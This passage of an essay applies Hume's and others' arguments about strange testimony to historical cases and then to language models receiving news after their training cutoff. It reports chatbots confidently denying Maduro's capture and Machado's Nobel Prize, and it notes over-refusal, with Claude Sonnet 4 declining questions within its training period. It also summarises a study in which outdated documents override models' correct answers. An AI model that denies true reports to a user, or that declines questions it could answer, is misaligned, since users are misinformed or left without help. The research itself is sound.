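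This may explain why nobody worries about how many editions separate us from Caesar, but it doesn't show that the worry is unfounded. If a text loses one part in a thousand of its credit at each step, Hooper's method leaves it with about 37 per cent after a thousand steps, whether or not the steps are alike. Hooper gave a better answer himself when he pointed out that copyists in different places and languages make different mistakes, so scholars can correct many of the mistakes by comparing copies. Also, a mistake somewhere in a copy is probably not in the sentence that matters. If a reader has five-sixths of certainty that a text of six equally important statements is free of error, Hooper calculates that he has 35/36 of certainty about any one of them.

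Hooper went too far when he added that agreement among several lines of copies after seventy transmissions could make a story more credible than the first reporter in any one line did. That is possible only if the lines began with different witnesses. If they all go back to one writer, comparing them can recover what he wrote, but any mistake he made about the event will be in every copy. Paul says in his first letter to the Corinthians that more than five hundred people saw the risen Jesus at one time. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, this is one report that there were five hundred witnesses, not five hundred reports, and the millions of Bibles that contain it are evidence only of what Paul wrote.

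## How strange reports were received and how they turned out

Later inquirers have checked some strange reports about nature, though nobody can now question the five hundred people Paul mentions. They found that people had doubted some true reports and believed some false ones. We can therefore ask what hearers who did not yet know the answer would have concluded if they had applied Locke's marks of good testimony, Hume's maxim or Millican's repaired maxim. Hume's maxim depends on how often testimony of that kind is false, and Millican's on how likely that particular false report was.

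### The sun on the right

According to Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, the Egyptian king Necho sent Phoenician sailors down the Red Sea around 600 BC to sail round Libya, as the Greeks called Africa. Each autumn they landed, sowed grain and waited for the harvest, and in the third year they came back through the Strait of Gibraltar. In the translation in Livius' *Herodotus on the First Circumnavigation of Africa*, they said they had the sun on their right as they sailed west round the southern end of Libya. Herodotus did not believe this, "though others may".

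In Greece the midday sun is always in the south, to the left of a ship sailing west, but beyond the southern tropic it is always in the north. A note in A. D. Godley's edition of Herodotus' *Histories* (1920) points out that the sun would have been on the right of a ship sailing west around the Cape of Good Hope, so the detail Herodotus rejected helps to confirm the voyage.

Herodotus believed the sailors' account of the voyage except for what they said about the sun. By Locke's marks he had some reason for caution, since he heard the story more than a century later and the sailors had a king to please. By Hume's maxim he was right to reject the detail about the sun, because sailors often tell false stories and no Greek had seen such a thing. Under the repaired maxim, he would have asked how likely someone who had not made the voyage was to invent that detail. Suppose half of all crews who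 had really sailed round Africa would mention the sun, but only one in fifty crews who made up the voyage would think of it. The detail Herodotus rejected would then multiply the odds that the crew made the voyage, rather than invented it, by 25.

That figure may be too generous. In the southern Red Sea, the midday sun is in the north for some weeks around midsummer, so a sailor who had been only that far could have used what he saw to invent a longer voyage. The report of the sun's position is good evidence that somebody had gone well south, but weaker evidence that anyone rounded the Cape. History Is Now Magazine's *An Ancient Circumnavigation of Africa* reports that the Egyptologist Alan Lloyd thinks the expedition fits badly with Egyptian priorities, and that archaeologists have found no direct trace of it.

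### Pytheas and the jellyfish sea

Around 320 BC a Greek called Pytheas sailed from Massalia, now Marseille, to Britain and perhaps far beyond it. His book has not survived, and much of what we know of it comes from the geographer Strabo, who wrote some three centuries later and called him an arch-liar. According to Pytheas, the midsummer sun did not set in Thule, a land six days' sail north of Britain and close to a frozen sea. He said that in that region there was a mixture of land, sea and air, like a jellyfish, that nobody could walk or sail on. He claimed to have seen this substance himself and to know the rest from hearsay. Modern readers often take the substance to be slushy sea ice in fog.

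Strabo disbelieved Pytheas for several reasons. He quotes the historian Polybius, who could not believe that Pytheas, a private man with little money, had travelled so far. He adds that people who had seen Britain and Ireland never mentioned Thule. He also thought Pytheas had badly misjudged the distance from Gaul to Kent, and that someone who told such falsehoods about known places would hardly tell the truth about unknown ones. This test is sensible, and much the same as the one Fricker's advice would give the man in the valley. But a wrong distance can be a mistake or another writer's misquotation, and travellers who had never gone north of Britain would not have mentioned Thule even if it existed.

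Strabo did not have the king of Siam's excuse for disbelief, because he accepted that ice could bear horses. Elsewhere in his *Geography*, he reports that a general won a cavalry battle in winter on the same strait, near the Black Sea, where he had won a naval battle in summer.

Locke's marks and Hume's maxim would both have left Strabo doubtful, since Pytheas was a single witness and travellers' tales are often false. Under the repaired maxim, the midnight sun doesn't help Pytheas much, because Greek astronomers could calculate that in the far north the sun doesn't set at midsummer, so an educated liar might have included it. His report of a jellyfish-like sea helps him more, because no theory predicted it and someone inventing a frozen ocean would more naturally have made it hard. Strabo had good reason to doubt the voyage, but not enough to be so sure that Pytheas was lying.

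### Stones that the Academy would not accept

On 13 September 1768, harvesters near Lucé, in western France, heard thunderclaps and a loud hiss and saw a stone plunge into a field. They found it half-buried and too hot to pick up. A clergyman sent a piece to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, where three chemists, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, examined it. According to Ursula Marvin's history of early meteorite research, they concluded that the stone was sandstone rich in pyrite, an iron sulphide, and that lightning had struck it on the ground. Lavoisier read this conclusion to the Academy in 1769. Lacroix, in *Les Météorites tombées en France et dans ses Colonies*, quotes their flat statement that the stone had not fallen from the sky.

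In *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, the sociologist Ron Westrum (1978) studied how reports of stones falling from the sky reached scholars and why scholars rejected them for so long. The chemists had good reasons for doubt. Country people had long treasured "thunderstones" that supposedly came down with lightning, but according to Westrum, scholars had identified most of these as fossils or prehistoric tools. Old chronicles that recorded showers of stones also recorded showers of blood, milk and flesh. Newton had taught that the space between the planets was empty of solid bodies, so a stone seemed to have nowhere to fall from.

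In 1769, both versions of the maxim supported doubt about a single stone. But while the chemists were working, a second stone arrived from Normandy, and soon a third came from Artois, both closely resembling the first. The chemists concluded from the second stone only that lightning is more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite. Suppose that a rock struck by lightning had a 1 in 20 chance of matching the Lucé stone in its black crust, grey interior and specks of metal. The chance of two matches would be 1 in 400, while stones that had fallen from a common source would probably match. To explain the resemblance, the chemists added an assumption about lightning for which they had no other evidence.

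At first, having more witnesses did not make reports of falling stones more credible. In July 1790 a bright fireball exploded over south-western France, and stones fell on villages around Barbotan. Saint-Amans, a professor who found the story funny, asked for an official statement. To his surprise he received one, signed by the mayor, declaring that at least 300 citizens had seen the fall. Pierre Bertholon, the editor who published it, pitied a whole town for trying to certify "a physically impossible phenomenon". He treated the witnesses as Hume had treated those at the tomb in Paris.

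In 1796 the editors of another journal printed a physicist's account of the same fall and made a better argument. They wrote that a fireball dazzles and shocks everyone who sees it, so people assume it has landed close by. People run to look, find a blackish stone and conclude that it has just fallen. Once the story spreads, people throughout the district will find thousands. Any number of honest witnesses can make this same mistake, so an investigator would need evidence from the stones themselves to rule it out.

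Some scholars also treated the lack of reports as evidence against falling meteors. John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society, argued in 1759 that if meteors fell to the ground, there would have been strong evidence of it long before. Westrum calls this the fallacy of complete reporting. Suppose there had been twenty falls. If Pringle had a 90 per cent chance of hearing about each one, hearing of none would be nearly conclusive evidence against them. If he had only a 2 per cent chance, he would hear of none about 67 per cent of the time, so not having heard of any would be weak evidence. Ridicule kept some reports out of print, so the scholars' disbelief contributed to the lack of reports they cited.

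### What changed minds at L'Aigle

Opinion about falling stones began to shift before the shower at L'Aigle. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book that listed 18 observed falls and connected them with fireballs. He had never seen a meteorite and worked from reports he found in a library. But accounts from different centuries shared odd details, such as thunder from a clear sky and black crusts on the stones. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon published analyses of stones from England, Italy, Bohemia and India. The stones were similar in composition, and their metal contained nickel.

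Eugène Patrin, a French mineralogist, objected that Howard had trusted "mere laborers" and that love of the marvellous was science's most dangerous enemy. De Bournon replied that country people were the ones who saw stones fall because most fell in the countryside. He added that chance could not explain why the same unusual kind of stone kept turning up where people had seen one fall, whatever the witnesses' rank. Patrin eventually conceded. Saint-Amans compared the stones from Barbotan with Howard's descriptions and found that they seemed identical. Westrum reports that Saint-Amans decided one should suspend judgment even about a fact that looked absurd.

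On 26 April 1803, at about one in the afternoon, a fireball crossed a clear sky near L'Aigle in Normandy. After three explosions, nearly 3,000 stones fell, the largest weighing 17 pounds. The minister of the interior sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, aged 29, to investigate. Biot was already inclined to believe that stones fell from the sky, but his method was good. He approached L'Aigle by a roundabout route and asked people on the way what they had heard or seen, and from which direction.

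It is unclear how many people Biot questioned. The Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* mentions hundreds of interviews, but another article by the same library mentions dozens. Biot's report describes witnesses in about twenty scattered hamlets. Cambridge Blog's *Jean-Baptiste Biot* (2021) lists travellers, coachmen, clergymen and professional people among them. According to Amusing Planet's *The L'Aigle Meteorite Shower And The Birth of Meteoritics* (2024), Biot argued that people so different could not have colluded. They had no common cause to serve, unlike the Jansenists in Paris. Some villagers did have a financial interest, because dealers were soon selling the stones to collectors. But a local man had described the fall in a letter a week after it happened, probably before there was much of a market.

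The physical evidence addressed the possibility that the witnesses had all made the same mistake. Biot searched the district's foundries, ironworks and mines and found nothing like the stones. Nobody in the area had owned such stones before the explosion, and there was no volcano that could have produced them. The stones lay within an ellipse about 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, with its long axis along the fireball's path and the largest stones near one end. If frightened people had picked up any dark stone they saw, the stones would have been local rocks, found wherever those people lived. Chemists in Paris had meanwhile found that the stones closely resembled those from earlier falls.

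After this, few scholars still denied that stones fell from the sky. The report met all of Locke's criteria for credible testimony. Applied crudely, Hume's maxim would still have required disbelief, because most testimony about thunderstones had been false. By the repaired maxim, Biot's readers should have compared the probability of the fall with the probability that, if nothing had fallen, scattered villagers would all report a fall and produce thousands of foreign stones in that pattern. The second probability was extremely small, so they were right to believe the report.

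Westrum thinks that scholars needed a way to evaluate the reports, unimpeachable eyewitnesses and a theory before they could accept that stones fell from the sky. The theory that helped most was Laplace and Biot's mistaken suggestion that volcanoes on the moon threw the stones to Earth. Westrum says that most scholars did not feel that an explanation was possible until then, although Chladni had already correctly proposed that the stones came from space. Even a mistaken theory could raise the prior probability of a fall, because it showed that stones could fall without breaking any law of nature.

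### Bat-men on the moon

In August 1835 the *New York Sun*, a cheap daily, printed six articles about discoveries by Sir John Herschel, a famous English astronomer who really was observing at the Cape of Good Hope. The articles said that Herschel had used an enormous new telescope to see forests, bison, beavers that walked upright, and winged men on the moon. The *Sun* said it had taken the account from a supplement to the *Edinburgh Journal of Science*. Edgar Allan Poe, who had published his own moon story that summer, later judged that not one person in ten had disbelieved the *Sun*'s account. He added that most of the doubters knew no astronomy and could only say that the story was too far out of the usual way. These doubters were right, although they used the same reasoning as the king of Siam.

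Richard Adams Locke, a reporter at the *Sun*, wrote the articles. According to the usual account, he admitted this to a reporter from the *Journal of Commerce*, which was about to reprint them and denounced them instead. The *New York Herald* also named him. The Edinburgh journal had closed a few years earlier, and nobody could produce the supplement.

Readers who applied the philosopher Locke's marks would have quickly seen that the story was false. Herschel's name made it seem to come from an honest and skilled witness, but he had not testified to anything. Readers had only the word of a newspaper, which wanted to sell copies and claimed to be reprinting a journal's account from his assistant. The other papers that reprinted the story added no independent testimony. The story was also inconsistent. Poe pointed out that the telescope supposedly magnified 42,000 times, which would make the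 moon, 240,000 miles away, look as it would from nearly six miles. Yet the articles described the eyes of a small bird, which nobody can see from that distance.

Hume's maxim also gives the right answer, since a newspaper is far more likely to invent a story than an astronomer is to find winged men. The repaired maxim gives the believers slightly more support, because a hoaxer could have invented many other things. But serious writers of the time discussed life on the moon, which made its discovery somewhat less improbable and also made it a good subject for a hoax. A New Yorker could not visit the Cape to check the story, but he could have waited a few months for a letter from Herschel.

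### Blondlot's rays

The case of N-rays is harder, because the witnesses were honest and expert. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named after his city. He detected it by watching a small spark, and later a faintly glowing screen, become slightly brighter in a dark room. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, said they saw the effect, and some reported rays coming from nerves and muscles. Physicists in Britain and Germany looked for the effect and saw nothing.

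The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In one experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and an observer read off the positions where the screen brightened. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept reporting the same positions. Wood published this in *Nature*, and interest in the rays soon collapsed outside France. When a French journal later proposed a test with sealed boxes, Blondlot declined.

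By Locke's marks, N-rays had a good case at first, with many skilled witnesses who had no obvious reason to lie. The failures abroad were contrary testimony and should have lowered confidence. Hume's maxim would not have required anyone to reject the rays at once, because physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, so another new radiation was not very improbable. The repaired maxim would have directed attention to how the observers worked. They were judging tiny changes at the limit of vision and knew what they were supposed to see, so they were quite likely to report a brightening whether or not there was one, and a hundred such observers could share the error. Wood's trick showed that the reports were the same with and without the prism, so their likelihood ratio for the supposed spectrum was about 1.

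Biot and Wood looked for evidence that did not depend on what witnesses expected. Biot found such evidence in the stones. Wood found that the observers' readings did not depend on the apparatus.

### Remembered and forgotten reports

These cases can't show how often strange reports are true. People remember the falling stones because the scholars were wrong, and the moon hoax because it was so funny, but almost everyone has forgotten the thousands of dull false reports that people rightly ignored. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 strange reports are true, and that people remember 9 of those but only one in fifty of the false ones. They will remember about 29 reports, of which 31 per cent are true, compared with 1 per cent of all 1,000.

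Westrum notes that believers in sea serpents or flying saucers often cite the meteorites to show that scientists reject new things without good reason, while critics reply that the evidence for meteorites was very different. He says that scientists' distrust of unusual reports ordinarily serves them well, because such reports so often come from fraud or error. Joséf Izarn's 1803 table of reported falls included stones that had really fallen, but also falls of mercury and "viscous matter".

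Stories about disbelief can also be false. Marvin found no evidence that Thomas Jefferson, then president, said of a meteorite fall in Connecticut in 1807 that two Yankee professors were more likely to lie than stones were to fall from the sky. Writers on meteorites often quote the remark, which would illustrate Hume's maxim well. The nearest source is a eulogy of 1826, in which the speaker recalled a senator's account of Jefferson calling the report "all a lie". In a surviving letter of 1808, Jefferson wrote, "We certainly are not to deny what we cannot account for".

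### Children and the smallest doll

Psychologists can avoid the problem of selective memory by making the strange report themselves. Ronfard, Chen and Harris (2018), in *The Emergence of the Empirical Stance*, showed Chinese preschool and elementary school children five Russian dolls of different sizes and asked which was the heaviest. Almost all chose the biggest. An experimenter then told half the children that the smallest doll was the heaviest, which was false, and told the others that the biggest was. Most children agreed with her, even when she contradicted what they had just said. She then left them alone with the dolls.

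The older children explored the dolls more after hearing the surprising claim than after hearing the expected one. The preschoolers rarely explored the dolls in either case. When the experimenter came back, the children who had explored were likely to reject her false claim. According to NPR Illinois (2017), the lesson is about learning to look for evidence, and not only about becoming more critical of what others say.

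Preschoolers outside China behaved the same way. *Preschoolers in Belarus and Turkey accept an adult's counterintuitive claim* reports the same experiment with 74 children in Belarus and 79 in Turkey, who also accepted the claim and did not set out to test it. *Testing What You're Told* (2021) reports the same task with 171 preschoolers and 128 elementary school children from the United States and China, who again typically began by choosing the biggest doll. Hermansen, Harris and others found in *Checking out the unexplained* (2024) that children become more sceptical of surprising claims as they get older.

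This pattern fits Reid's view that credulity is strongest in small children and that experience restrains it. But the children may have agreed with the adult only out of politeness, so the experiments may overstate how much they believed. The children also chose whether to pick up the dolls, and those who did may have already doubted the claim. In that case, handling the dolls doesn't fully explain why they later rejected it.

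It isn't foolish for a child to believe an adult about something surprising, either. Lane (2018), in *Children's Belief in Counterintuitive and Counter-perceptual Messages*, points out that children may regularly meet claims that defy their knowledge or perceptions in science classes and museums. For example, a teacher who says that the Earth is spinning is right, even though the child feels no motion. If most of the strange things adults tell a child in earnest are true, the child has good reason to take the next one seriously. The older children took the claim seriously and also checked it by picking up the dolls, which took a few seconds.

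## How language models receive reports of events after their training

The older children could check what the adult had told them by picking up the dolls, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can't handle objects. Almost everything it can draw on is text that people wrote, so its position is much like that of the scholar who has spent his life in one library.

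Developers make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word. After "The capital of France is", the model will produce "Paris", because that is how people usually finish the sentence. The numbers are not a list of facts, and they do not reliably record where a fact came from. In post-training, developers train the model further, partly on sample conversations, so that it answers questions instead of only continuing the text.

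A language model's training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the latest Claude models, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the model of that name.

### The last months before the cutoff

A model usually knows less about the last months before its training cutoff than about earlier years, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose they write 1,000 pages about an election in its first month and 200 a month for the next two years. A model whose training text ends after the first month gets about a sixth of those pages.

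Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year followed the word "In" in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model whose data runs to December 2023. The most common year was more than a decade earlier: 2008 in the first part of the pre-training text and 2010 in the second.

Anthropic therefore publishes two dates for some models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists the training data cutoff separately. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. Haiku 4.5 was trained on some news from the five months in between, but what it learned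 about them could easily have large gaps and errors.

A model can learn of later events from the user or from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer gives the model at the start of a conversation. The system prompt often includes the date. The unofficial copy of Claude's prompt used in elvec1o's *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* gives it as Friday, April 17, 2026. Anthropic also used to include a note about Donald Trump's presidency. According to daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the company dropped the note once the new model's training cutoff had moved to January 2026.

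The third way is a web search, in which software fetches pages and adds their text to the conversation. In all three cases, the model receives the news as text, and its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. A user who persuades a chatbot of something in one conversation may therefore have to do so again in the next.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reports that the soldiers took them from their home on a military base and put them aboard a US warship. The same day, a Justice Department plane carrying Maduro landed at an air base in Newburgh, New York.

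Hours after the raid, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela and that Maduro had not been captured. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

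The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *Wired*'s executive editor consulted, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. ChatGPT also suggested why a person might be confused, with reasons such as sensational headlines, social media misinformation, and mixing up sanctions or criminal charges with military action.

*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour, since the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a research group on digital journalism at Columbia University, did not think the cutoff could fully explain them. On 5 January its staff put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

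The Tow Center's explanation is that the first question did not trigger a search. Searching takes time and computing power, so an automatic system decides whether to search for each question, and the companies don't disclose how that system works. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that Perplexity had flagged the magazine's question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it. The Tow Center argues in CJR that if a company advertises live search, its product is defective when it fails to search on a plain question about current events.

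That is fair, and it probably explains why the answer was out of date. But one correct reply on 5 January is weak evidence, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one try to the next. The missing search doesn't explain why ChatGPT was so sure, either. Without a search, it could still have answered that it had no information about January 2026. Instead it treated the raid's absence from its training text as evidence against the raid, much as John Pringle had treated the lack of reports of fallen meteors. Text from 2024 would not have mentioned the raid whether or not it happened.

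Other people got similar answers. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions within days of the raid, and reported that most of the replies were accurate. In April, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduced a long dispute with ChatGPT over whether Maduro had been captured.

### Machado's Nobel Peace Prize

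Three days after the raid, the philosopher Brian Earp was reading a *New York Times* article about María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, which mentioned that she had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He asked ChatGPT 5.2 why she had won, and he reproduces the exchange in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp 2026).

ChatGPT answered that Machado had not received the prize. She had won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024 with Edmundo González Urrutia, and people often loosely call that a peace prize. Earp remembered the headlines about her Nobel, so he pasted in the sentence from the *New York Times*. ChatGPT replied that the passage was "factually wrong", that the newspaper had either confused the two prizes or misstated the facts, and that it should print a correction. Earp began to doubt his own memory. He searched Google and sent ChatGPT a screenshot of what he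 found, but he writes that it kept denying that she had won.

Machado had won the prize for 2025. ChatGPT's answer was persuasive partly because she really had won the Sakharov Prize. The chemists who examined the stone from Lucé had similarly explained it by lightning, which really does strike rocks. In both cases, a familiar fact was used to explain how the report could be false, and nobody had checked whether the explanation was true.

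Strangeness can't be the main reason for this denial. The king of Siam rejected something unlike anything he had ever seen, but somebody wins the Nobel Peace Prize in most years, and an opposition leader who already has a major human rights award is an obvious candidate. Even the seizure of Maduro had a precedent, since American forces captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1990.

### How often models decline to answer

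These are anecdotes, and people share a chatbot's worst answers more readily than its correct ones. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested many models on the same questions. They drew 1,713 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, choosing questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One was about who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). They instructed each model not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know.

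Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human judges on a sample of 500 questions. Pęzik and colleagues ordered the scores by event date and used a statistical method to find where they suddenly dropped. They also recorded how often each model declined to answer.

| Model | When accuracy drops | Declined before the drop | Declined after it |
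|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | December 2024 | 46.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4 | late 2024 to January 2025 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 0.4% | 12.6% |

The models that seldom declined mostly gave wrong answers instead. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average score of 0.19 after the drop. Any answer with some merit scored at least 1, so the model gave such answers to at most 19 per cent of the questions. It declined another 32 per cent, so it must have answered nearly half the questions with nothing that matched the correct answer. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the same calculation puts the share of such wrong answers at almost three quarters. These rates may be higher in ordinary use, because users rarely remind a chatbot that it may say "I don't know".

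Claude Sonnet 4's caution about recent events extended to events within its training period. It declined 95 per cent of the questions about events after December 2024, but also 47 per cent of those about the nearly two years before that. Its accuracy first dropped on questions about events in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to about then and added a smaller amount of later text. If so, the company's declared cutoff of January 2025 would be correct but would overstate how much the model learned about 2024.

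Models' statements about their own cutoffs are also unreliable. Grok-4's stated cutoff was November 2023, a year before the date its developer, xAI, declares and the test supports. GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff was September 2021, while OpenAI declares July 2024 and the test points to September 2023. A user who asks a chatbot how recent its information is may therefore get an answer that is years off.

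The test covers only questions that are obviously about a dated event. Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, without mentioning a date, whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed treatment or other measures. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's likely cutoff. The question contained no surprising claim for the model to deny, but the model relied on older, less protective American limits and did not say that its information might be out of date.

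### What year the model takes it to be

A model could avoid some of these mistakes if it allowed for the time since its cutoff. Developers supply the date for this purpose, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well that works. They used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. In the first, they gave the model openings such as "In 1960 there", with different years, and checked whether it rated "was" and "were" or "is", "are" and "will" as more likely to come next. By this measure, the model's current year is the one at which the present and future forms become more likely than the past ones. In the second, they asked the model for the year in ten different wordings.

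In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the year implied by the verbs was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. The year a model states comes from post-training. Before post-training, versions of OLMo 2 trained on text up to 2023 gave years between 2011 and 2016, and afterwards they gave 2023 every time.

Van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the system prompt, trying 351 years in all. The stated year moved to the new one 94.6 per cent of the time, but the year implied by the verbs did so only 1.7 per cent of the time. Further training on text with shifted dates moved the verbs to the intended year in only one of eight models.

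So a model can report the date it has been given and still write as if the last year of its training were the present. This evidence is limited, because the models were fairly small and the choice between "was" and "will" in one short phrase may matter little when a larger model works through a question. But the result is consistent with a chatbot giving today's date correctly and then naming last year's officeholders. Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite reports of the opposite problem, where a model gets its own cutoff wrong and refuses questions it could have answered.

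### Improbable and impossible sentences

To judge a strange report well, a hearer has to distinguish unusual events from impossible ones, as Hume tried to do in the case of the Indian prince. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make this distinction by comparing the probabilities that 35 pre-trained models assigned to pairs of sentences differing in one word. In the hardest comparison, one sentence described a possible but unlikely event, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket. The other described an impossible event but used a word more closely related to the context, such as a brake giving the car the ticket.

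There were 154 such pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. In both languages, no model did better than chance on this comparison, and many did worse, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. Models did much better when the impossible word had nothing to do with the subject, as when a stamp gave the ticket. In a separate test on ten versions of a model called Pythia, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), neither larger size nor longer training raised performance on the hardest comparison above chance.

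The probability a model gives a sentence depends on how common the words are and how well they go together, as well as on whether the event is possible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, therefore examined the numbers inside the models. They used sets of sentences like those about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they recorded the model's internal numbers at the end of each sentence, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences. This average is a direction along which the model separates the two categories. They then tested the direction on new sentences.

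In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences as well as the probabilities did or better, sometimes by a wide margin, including on the kind of misleading pairs that Michaelov and colleagues had used. The models contained the information, but their sentence probabilities didn't reliably reflect it. The distinction between improbable and impossible appeared last during training, after cruder ones such as probable against impossible. Lepori and colleagues note that young children also have trouble with the later distinction.

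The two papers use the word "impossible" differently. Michaelov and colleagues call a brake that issues parking tickets impossible, but Lepori and colleagues would call it inconceivable and reserve "impossible" for breaches of natural law, such as baking a cake in a freezer. Neither team asked a model to judge a report of an event. Maduro's capture was not impossible in either sense, so a failure to tell impossible events from unlikely ones would hardly explain why ChatGPT denied it.

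### Outdated documents that override correct answers

Models can also accept what a document says too easily. Earlier experiments, including one by Wu, Wu and Zou in 2024, found that a false document can override a model's correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested documents that were once accurate but had gone out of date. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron*, a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

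Researchers asked a model a question on its own and, if it gave the current answer, asked again with an outdated document added. Even with no instruction to trust the document, 30 per cent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 per cent of a Qwen model's became wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent. GPT-5.5 was more accurate but no more resistant, abandoning 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

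Models followed a current document in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so they could use documents, but they didn't reliably distinguish current ones from obsolete ones. In a further test on 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, which made little difference. But when the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

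The same kind of system can thus reject a true report from this morning's newspaper and accept a false one from an old manual. One possible reason is that a user told ChatGPT the news, while the models in the experiment received the old medical advice as reference material, which developers train models to use. Another is that the advice was once standard, so a model was probably trained on a great deal of text supporting it. These experiments can't separate the two explanations. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't vary how far a document departed from what a model had learned, so their figures don't show whether models follow anything like Hume's diminution principle.

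### Newer models and search

The gap between a model's training and its use has shrunk for some models. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* questioned was about fifteen months past its cutoff. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, its cutoff was two or three months old. Maduro's capture now falls well within the training period of the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they should know of it without a search, though their training still doesn't cover events after their own cutoffs.

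Developers have also tried to make models search more consistently. Anthropic appears to have added a section on searching to Claude's system prompt with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, though the text comes from unofficial copies, so the exact wording is uncertain. In Leaked System Prompts' *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, including who leads a country, and its "confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". The programmer Simon Willison quotes a related instruction that Claude must look for a suitable tool before telling a user that it lacks access to some information.

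If Claude follows these instructions, it should now search when asked a question like *Wired*'s. That is an improvement over letting the model decide whether to search, since it may take the question for fraud. But a search can return both old and new pages, and the models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments were bad at telling them apart. A method that ranked pages partly by date reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and it needed accurate dates. Anthropic also says that an organisation's administrator can turn search off. The model then has only its training, the date if someone has supplied it, and whatever the user says.

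## What the arguments advise a model whose picture is out of date

A chatbot with no search tool that is told about an event that happened after its training cutoff is in much the same position as Hume's Indian prince when he was told about frost. Hume and his critics never considered such a case, so applying their arguments to a language model extends them, sometimes in ways they might not have accepted. But they argued at length about what a person may conclude from never having come across something, and ChatGPT seems to have drawn such a conclusion when it denied that US forces had captured Maduro.

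### What a missing memory shows

Let E be the raid of January 2026, and let S be the absence of any trace of it in a model whose training text ends in September 2024. The trace would be missing whether or not the raid happened:

Pr(S | E) / Pr(S | not-E) = 1/1 = 1

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the missing trace gives the model no reason to think the raid less probable.

Hume applies the same reasoning to place in his footnote on Muscovy. The people of Sumatra had no experience of water in a Russian winter, just as a model whose training ended in 2024 had no data on whether anyone captured Maduro in 2026. In Hume's terms, the report of his capture did not conform to the model's training data, but it was not contrary to it either. Hume wrote only about climates, so applying his argument to later events is an extension of it.

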